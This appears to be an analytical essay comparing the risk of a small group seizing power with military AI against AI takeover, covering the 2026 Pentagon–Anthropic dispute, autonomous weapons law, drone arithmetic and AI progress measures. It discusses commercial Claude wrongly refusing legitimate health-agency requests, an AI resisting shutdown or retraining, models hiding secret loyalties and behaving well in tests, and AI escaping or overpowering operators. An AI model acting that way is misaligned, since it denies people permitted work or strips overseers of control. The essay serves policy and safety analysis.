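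Rulers who need fewer willing soldiers may still depend on a larger power. Myanmar's generals came to rely more on China even as their need for willing soldiers fell. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* credits Chinese diplomatic, military and economic backing with helping the junta contain an offensive that had captured 28 towns.

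## Who decides what military AI may be ordered to do?

In the United States, the president and his defence secretary largely decide what military AI may do, and they can rewrite many of the rules that limit them. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two extra limits in its contract, and the government barred the company from defence work. Premise 4, that a few people can command the new weapons, is more likely to hold if nobody outside that group can refuse them anything.

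### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

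That autumn the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

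Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said today's AI could not do some things safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the defence department six months to phase it out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. But on the morning of 4 March, Hegseth's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

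Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

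The other law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the government's use of it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

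Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

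The case was still open in late November 2026, and the government could meanwhile keep making contractors remove Claude from federal work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had already planned to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July company statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these limits look at least as strict as the two that Anthropic lost its contract over.

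Amodei told his staff that the protections OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater", but he runs a rival company. Whether the protections work may depend on who interprets the terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. If the term excludes any weapon that a person could stop in time, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a thousand drones watched by one officer.

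OpenAI says a company should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the highest-risk uses. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. So a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can probably find another, unless Congress imposes the same limits on all suppliers.

### Should a contractor have a say?

Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the people must make decisions about war, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael said, for example, that Anthropic had expected the department to telephone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one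 of the two limits, but a commander under missile attack doesn't have time to wait for a company's lawyers to answer.

At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges also worried that Claude was unpredictable. One called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to be careful with all such models, including those that replaced Claude.

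People who worry about rule by a few have their own reason to distrust a company's veto. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into military systems, and a company that could switch off an army's AI in a crisis would have great power over the state. Still, a right to refuse gives a company much less power than a right to command would. Anthropic's limits could have kept Claude out of a plot, but they gave the company no way to order the army to carry one out.

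Anthropic's best argument is that the law was written on the assumption that people would do the work of surveillance. Amodei told the department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an analyst needs an hour to assemble a file on one person from records that the government may lawfully buy. Assembling files on 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts a year. If software takes a second per file, a thousand computers can finish in three and a half days. The law already permitted each file, and people relied on the cost of labour to stop the government from assembling files on everyone.

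A similar gap exists for weapons. Soldiers have a reason to refuse plainly illegal orders because military law can punish them for obeying, but the threat of punishment can't deter a drone. The law can still punish whoever orders drones to take part in a coup, but only if the coup fails. Allowing "all lawful uses" also lets the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a judge hears a case, which may not happen until after the coup is over.

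In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have constrained the department only if its plans or its reading of the law changed.

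Anthropic's contractual limits on Claude would have been a weak defence against a coup in any case. Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. A president prepared to attack Congress would hardly be deterred by a contract. The limits could have had more effect years before a coup, by giving officials a reason not to build a surveillance programme or an autonomous force around Claude.

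### Too few fingers on the button

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei says his main worry about fully autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he completely rejects mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people. He is less absolute about autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them for defence.

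Amodei later imagined a single leader controlling 10 million drones, which would carry out commands that soldiers might refuse (reported in Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026).

How many fingers such an army needs depends on how many drones each person can direct. With $N$ drones and $s$ drones per person, the number of people is

$$L = \frac{N}{s}$$

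A typical Ukrainian attack uses four people per drone, so $s$ is 0.25. At that ratio, flying 10 million drones at once would take 40 million people, far more than any army has. If each person could direct 100 drones, it would take 100,000 people, many of whom might refuse to attack their own parliament. The number falls to ten only when one person can direct about a million drones. The army would also need people to charge, load and launch the drones. It would need a much larger supply of drones too, since 10 million is about five times as many as Ukraine built in 2024.

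Amodei describes a possible future army, well beyond today's small swarms. But the size of his example may make the danger look more remote than it is. A president could clear one building with a few hundred drones and a few dozen hand-picked people.

### A model that refuses

A developer could try to give a machine something like a soldier's ability to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to refuse as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power requires. It also tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections and a free press can hold that person to account. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

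Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, while on Claude Gov a monitor only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Whether Claude Gov would refuse to help with a coup therefore depends on its training, which outsiders cannot easily check.

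Refusals can also disrupt legitimate military work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In an invented example, a military model receives a million requests a year, ten of which come from coup plotters. If it refuses 99 percent of the plotters' requests and 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones, it will correctly refuse about ten requests and wrongly refuse about 1,000. This might be tolerable at headquarters, where an officer could review three refusals a day, but a wrong refusal by an air-defence system could get people killed before anyone reviewed it.

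The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such refusals legally risky for a supplier. If training a model not to do certain tasks counts as manipulating it, then training it not to join a coup presumably counts too. The defence secretary would still have to find that the refusal created a significant risk, but in a self-coup, the secretary making that finding might be one of the planners.

The Pentagon has meanwhile begun using what Vincent calls "military-tuned" models from other suppliers. Unless their developers keep a rule like the one in Claude's constitution, these models might not refuse a plotter's orders, and military systems are the ones a plotter would most want to obey.

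### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designs that leave the people in charge of a weapon with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department decides what is appropriate, so a person does not have to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

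The directive is mainly about keeping weapons under the control of the people who command them, so it offers little protection against those people. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update, and his memo calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A drone that obeyed the president would meet the chain-of-command requirement even if he were using it to stay in office illegally.

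The same memo forbids using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans. But it replaced an earlier national security memorandum, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), and a later president could replace it just as easily. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by November.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting guidance in April without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance says people now start each action but foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The guidance also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human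 is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official described present practice and the guidance's plans are for the future.

Inside the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. The act refers to any part of the Army, Navy or Air Force, so it should cover an Army drone as well as an Army platoon. But the Insurrection Act authorises the president to send troops against a rebellion, and largely leaves him to decide whether there is one. Federal prosecutors, who answer to the president's attorney general, would have to bring any charges under the Posse Comitatus Act.

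Automation would not change the text of these laws, but fewer people would have to worry about breaking them. A battalion sent to close a polling station includes hundreds of people who can ask whether the order is legal, while a drone unit doing the same job might have twenty.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a review conference that ended on 21 November, they instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant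 achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention without the opponents, as other countries did with landmines, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign.

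Even a strong treaty under this convention might not cover a coup. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A president who sent drones against demonstrators could call them rioters. Most proposals also focus on weapons that operate without enough human control, so drones flown by a loyal crew could remain legal.

The Red Cross proposal would help more than most others because it would prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. An army whose machines were all built to recognise tanks or radars would have fewer weapons it could use against a crowd. But a country with millions of anti-tank drones might need only new targeting software to make them attack people, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that nobody had written it.

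### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that developers write rules against models helping with coups, have independent groups test whether models follow those rules, and audit models for secret loyalties. It wants security strong enough that even a company's senior executives can't obtain a model without guardrails. It also says that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that legislatures should have their own technical experts. These proposals are for AI more advanced than today's, but Forethought thinks preparation has to start now.

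The United States partly meets the recommendation on suppliers, since several companies offer it military AI, though it has excluded one of them. If AI from three companies each controls a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's models affects only a third of the robots. But having three suppliers does not restrain a president whom all the robots obey, especially if every contract contains the same "any lawful use" clause. Buying from several companies also makes it harder to get systems to work together, which American forces already struggle to do with different manufacturers' drones.

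Before approving each new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers carry out a limited audit, comparing the model's answers to realistic prompts with expected behaviour. Anthropic cannot alter the model afterwards. The audits Forethought proposes would also examine the training data and the code, because a model with a secret loyalty might behave normally until it received a particular signal. Such audits take time, and in a race with China a general might prefer the newest model to a thoroughly checked one.

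The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic casts doubt on how far it relies on its tests of AI models. It had less reason to fear Claude if those tests can detect hidden behaviour, and if they can't, it should worry about every other supplier's models as well. The government can answer that it trusts those suppliers more, but that trust reflects its relations with their executives and is very little evidence of what their models contain.

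The recommendation that no single person should direct too much military AI conflicts with the American system of command, in which the president is commander-in-chief of all the armed forces. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of its highest operational headquarters (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). If the new command controlled most autonomous weapons, plotters would need the cooperation of only one headquarters, when they might otherwise need several.

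Congress could leave the president in command but require other officials to approve particular uses. Suppose there are five such officials. Each has a 95 percent chance of being reachable in time and, independently, a 30 percent chance of agreeing to an illegal order. (All these figures are invented.)

| Approvals required | Chance that enough can be reached | Chance that enough would agree to an illegal order |
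|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | almost 100% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.2% |

Requiring all five officials to approve an order nearly eliminates the danger, but the army would be unable to act in time in almost a quarter of emergencies. Requiring only three barely reduces readiness but leaves a much larger risk. These results also depend on who appoints the officials. If the president chose people who were each 90 percent likely to approve an illegal order, all five would approve it 59 percent of the time.

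Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It thinks government oversight and technically enforced terms of service are harder to remove because no one person can do it. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov had no technical enforcement, and Hegseth ended them by changing suppliers. He can also rewrite Directive 3000.09, and a company can change its model's constitution at any time. A statute would be harder to undo because a president would need Congress to repeal it, though he could still break it.

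A law requiring five signatures before military AI could use force would hinder the military much less if it applied only inside the country and made an exception for foreign attacks. An air-defence crew could then shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for signatures. A lawful government that needed to clear a parliament could usually spend an hour asking for approval.

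## Could this happen before autonomous superintelligence?

A leader with a small drone force and hand-picked crews could plausibly attempt a coup now, before any AI can overpower its operators. Machines are much less certain to replace a whole army or police force before then. So premise 5, that rule by a few becomes possible first, depends on how much force the few need.

The answer depends on whether a small group can automate enough force to matter before an AI can act beyond its operators' control and defeat their attempts to stop it. Limits on manufacturing and batteries, along with muddy terrain, slow the first development, while the second depends mostly on software.

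### Replacing 1.3 million people

Suppose a ruler wants to replace a force of 1.3 million people, about the size of the active-duty US military, with one machine per person. If factories deliver 100,000 capable machines a year, the replacement would take 13 years. That is longer than three American presidential terms, so voters and legislators would have several chances to stop it.

If output starts at 100,000 and doubles every year, the factories deliver 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and then 800,000 machines. The total passes 1.3 million in the fourth year. With first-year output $q$, the total after $t$ years is

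$$N(t) = q\,(2^t - 1)$$

The growth rate of production matters more than its starting level. At a constant 10,000 machines a year, reaching a target of 1.3 million would take 130 years. If output started at that level and doubled every year, it would take just over seven years.

Machines also wear out. If each one lasts five years, a constant output of 100,000 a year keeps at most 500,000 in service, so the ruler would never reach 1.3 million.

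Output depends heavily on the kind of machine. Ukraine builds millions of drones but has received only thousands of ground robots. The "capable" machine in the calculation would be even harder to make, because it would have to patrol a street and search a house.

Buying the machines also takes time. The Pentagon allowed two years for Replicator to field a few thousand. If the first delivery takes three years, the 13 years become 16 and the four become seven. A dictator could skip the tests and paperwork, but faults in the robots might then go unnoticed until an uprising.

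Even tested machines break down outdoors, and the robot that guarded a Ukrainian intersection needed servicing every two days. If only half of a ruler's machines work on a given day, he needs 2.6 million to have 1.3 million ready. Building that many takes 26 years instead of 13 if output stays constant, but less than five instead of four if output doubles every year.

One machine per person is a crude assumption. A ground robot may carry as much as several porters, but it can't treat the wounded. At one mechanic for every five machines, the force would still depend on 260,000 people. But software can do some of the work of an army's clerks and planners without any robot.

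A coup needs far fewer machines, so hardware is a weak limit on one. If a few battalions amount to 3,000 machines, factories that make 100,000 a year can supply them in 11 days, and factories that make 10,000 a year can do it in less than four months.

### How quickly is general AI improving?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test, and too few tasks were hard enough to find its limit.

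METR has since added longer tasks and published the results in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figures from another news outlet, The Information. If the trend continued for a year, the length would grow from 40 hours to about 400, or ten working weeks.

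Errors in the measured time horizons have a fairly small effect on the control clock. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 40-hour horizon might then be 17 hours or 92. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months.

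A larger problem is that equal proportional increases in the time horizon can reflect very different improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart thus took little improvement in AI ability.

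The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the tasks in METR's November tests that need judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

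This weakness could delay the point at which an AI can overpower its operators, since the AI would have to decide whom to deceive and when to act, with no automatic check on whether it had chosen well. But it might not need good judgement about everything, because some tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear test of success.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, autonomous superintelligence would arrive sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September the company estimated that a new model sped up its research by a factor of at least 1.5. So until the autumn, nobody had publicly shown a sustained doubling of the pace.

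On 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published stronger evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

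Those figures make a large difference to the control clock. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take 7.7 years at 1.3 times the pace, five years at twice the pace and 3.3 years at three times. It would take less time if the speedup kept growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident and changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the investigation.

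Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Growth in computing power did not speed up enough to explain it. Yet Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and still direct the work. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

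Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement about an index that covers easily checked tasks and a comparison period in which progress may have been unusually slow.

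Figures from OpenAI are less dramatic. The company says its internal version of a general capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. That is an increase of about a sixth, far from a doubling, although the periods differ. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives these numbers alongside OpenAI's record of how often its AI agents finish real research tasks without help:

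| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | Latest figure, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Its researchers say the key ideas behind its newest models still came mainly from people.

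Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that standard tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that AI can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 percent success rate. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

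Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that test results show how well AI does office work. However, the 80 percent standard is better suited to employers, who need agents that rarely fail, than to developers trying to contain them. A developer with thousands of agents has to worry about the one escape attempt that works, so a success rate of 10 percent would already be alarming.

Research speed is only indirect evidence about control. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 by autonomous AI agents. An agent that breaks into a computer without permission has acted beyond its operators' control, but it has not overpowered them if they can still switch it off. An AI might also become able to overpower its operators but never try to.

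### Forecasts and what they predict

The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, from 2025, is among the best-known early forecasts. According to Naam, it predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The forecast assumed a fast takeoff in coding, and the project has since updated it. Naam thinks the original overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than a hundred. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's finding puts the world several months ahead of the same scenario. They can disagree so widely because Naam compares the scenario's task lengths with work inside companies, while thezvi compares its pace of research.

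The second essay also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since the company uses it to direct its staff and impress investors. An automated researcher that accepts supervision would not have reached the end of the control clock.

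*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports a later date from the forecasting site Metaculus, where in February 2025 the community expected the first general AI system around mid-2030. To qualify, a system had to succeed in robotics and in a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. The forecast is therefore partly about when AI could supply physical force, and a system could pass every required test without being able to escape anyone's control.

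The measure someone starts from can move a forecast by years. Suppose the milestone is a task that takes a person a working month, or 160 hours. From a 40-hour horizon, AI needs two doublings, which take about seven months at METR's rate. From Naam's 16 minutes it needs just over nine doublings, which take almost three years at the same rate and more than nine years if each doubling takes a year. (Naam says progress on real tasks has been much slower than the forecasts, but the one-year doubling is an invented figure.)

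All these dates also depend on what companies and governments do. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, and President Trump opposed it. A slowdown would delay the control clock, but it might not delay drones, because their guidance software does not require the most advanced models. If drones were not delayed, premise 5 would be more likely to hold.

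### How long is the gap?

Some people expect AI to stay strong but limited for a long time. They think systems like today's could automate mines, factories and transport without leading to superintelligence, and that progress might stall for years before researchers found a better method. Factories could then supply the machines to replace soldiers and police while AI was still unable to outwit its owners, and even the 13-year replacement might finish before superintelligence arrived.

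The poor results on judgement tasks and the unreliability of agents in real offices fit this view. But METR did not find a bottleneck, which is evidence against a stall in the next year, and the view requires a stall of more than a year. The view also requires limited AI to be good at physical work, which is where Ukraine's robots still depend most on people.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI with human-level generality is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. Its reasons are that computers already work far faster than brains, developers can add processors more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull, and an AI that improves itself becomes better at further improvement. MIRI's example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The AI system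 AlphaGo Zero learned the game in three days without studying human play.

Go is a favourable example for MIRI's argument because its rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself and see at once who won, whereas nobody can run coups or wars in such numbers to train an AI. The comparison works better for programming and mathematics, the skills that AI research uses most, because computers can check the answers. MIRI's argument is therefore stronger about how quickly AI could improve itself than about how quickly it could learn to govern a country or defeat an army.

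A short gap would leave time for a coup but not for building 1.3 million machines. It would also undermine the plan to rule through obedient superhuman AI. MIRI thinks developers have no reliable way to give such a system the goals they intend, so a clique that built one would probably lose control of it along with everyone else, a problem existing drones would not have.

A third possibility is that AI speeds up weapons work as well as AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, further growth in research effort would come mostly from AI. The paper lists drone swarms among the destructive technologies that could follow.

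The force clock would probably speed up less than the control clock, because new weapons need field tests and factories. People's schedules would also cause delays. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, even though they were trying to hurry. Better software would help most with a small force, because it could make existing drones more useful.

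The table lists invented dates for each view, in years from now. All cases assume that plotters could assemble a coup force within two years.

| View of the gap | Enough machines for a coup | Machines replace 1.3 million people | AI can overpower its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 13 | 25 |
| Short | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| AI speeds up weapons too | 2 | 5 | 4 |

On these dates, the coup comes before the loss of control under all three views, but the full replacement does so only if the gap is long. If AI speeds up weapons work too, the replacement and the loss of control are so close in time that a year's delay at a robot factory, or a year's progress in keeping AI obedient, could determine which happens first.

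Plotters who took power in the second year would still need human police for years. If the gap were short, an AI able to overpower its operators would arrive while the plotters still depended on those police.

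## Which danger is greater, and does each make the other worse?

AI takeover has the worse possible outcome, because it could kill everyone. A coup needs much less capable AI and has far more precedents. Each danger also makes the other worse, since an army of machines built to obey a president could later become weapons for an AI that has stopped obeying him.

### The case for AI takeover

According to MIRI, AI companies are trying to sell AI that can finish long, difficult tasks. Such tasks repeatedly run into obstacles, so an AI that is good at them has to keep its goal and change its plans when something blocks them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which adapts to its opponent's moves but always keeps playing to win.

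Developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely, because they don't write them in directly. They train the AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food.

More resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. MIRI also thinks the AI would win a conflict with people. At a minimum, MIRI imagines an AI as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do about 190 years of thinking in a week, although their experiments would take longer.

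Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines that a system able to do anything a remote worker can arrives around 2036. Training it would take so much computing power that its owner could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, and design weapons.

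Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together, so his argument is only about whether they could succeed. MIRI argues that AIs would have goals that give them this motive, and that claim is the part most open to doubt. Developers can crudely inspect an AI and retrain it if it has gone wrong, whereas evolution could do neither with a brain. MIRI replies that an AI with bad goals would behave well during tests, and that nobody can safely test what it would do with a real chance to seize power. This is a good reason to be very unsure about such an AI's goals, but a weaker reason to be confident that they would be deadly.

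### The comparison

| | Rule by a few | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Ability required | For a coup, existing drones and loyal crews; for lasting rule without public cooperation, much better machines | AI that can outwit or outnumber people and keep its computers running |
| Whose intent | A leader or a small group of plotters | Nobody's, if training produces the wrong goals |
| What could stop it | Soldiers, officials, courts, voters, rival forces, or AI that refuses | Better control of AI, shutting it down in time, or not building it |
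| Warning signs | Personal guards, loyalty tests for officers, attacks on courts and elections | Agents that leave their test environments, hide their work or coordinate without permission |
| Reversibility | Possible while the ruler needs people; doubtful afterwards | Probably impossible once AI controls enough weapons and industry |
| Worst outcome | Mass killing or permanent tyranny | Human extinction |
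| Evidence so far | Many coups and dictatorships, but no state seized with AI weapons | Attacks by AI agents on outside systems, but no lasting escape from human control |

The difference in intent affects which remedies can work. A country can lower the risk of a coup by keeping ambitious people away from the army's AI systems, but that would not protect it from an AI that developed the wrong goals while honest engineers were training it.

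Warning signs may come too late for either danger. Karnofsky expects some signs before an AI takeover, but he points out that in civil wars people quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together. Until then, rebels mostly avoid attacks that are sure to fail. In Singh's account of coups, officers also wait to see who is winning, so a quiet army is weak evidence that its officers are loyal.

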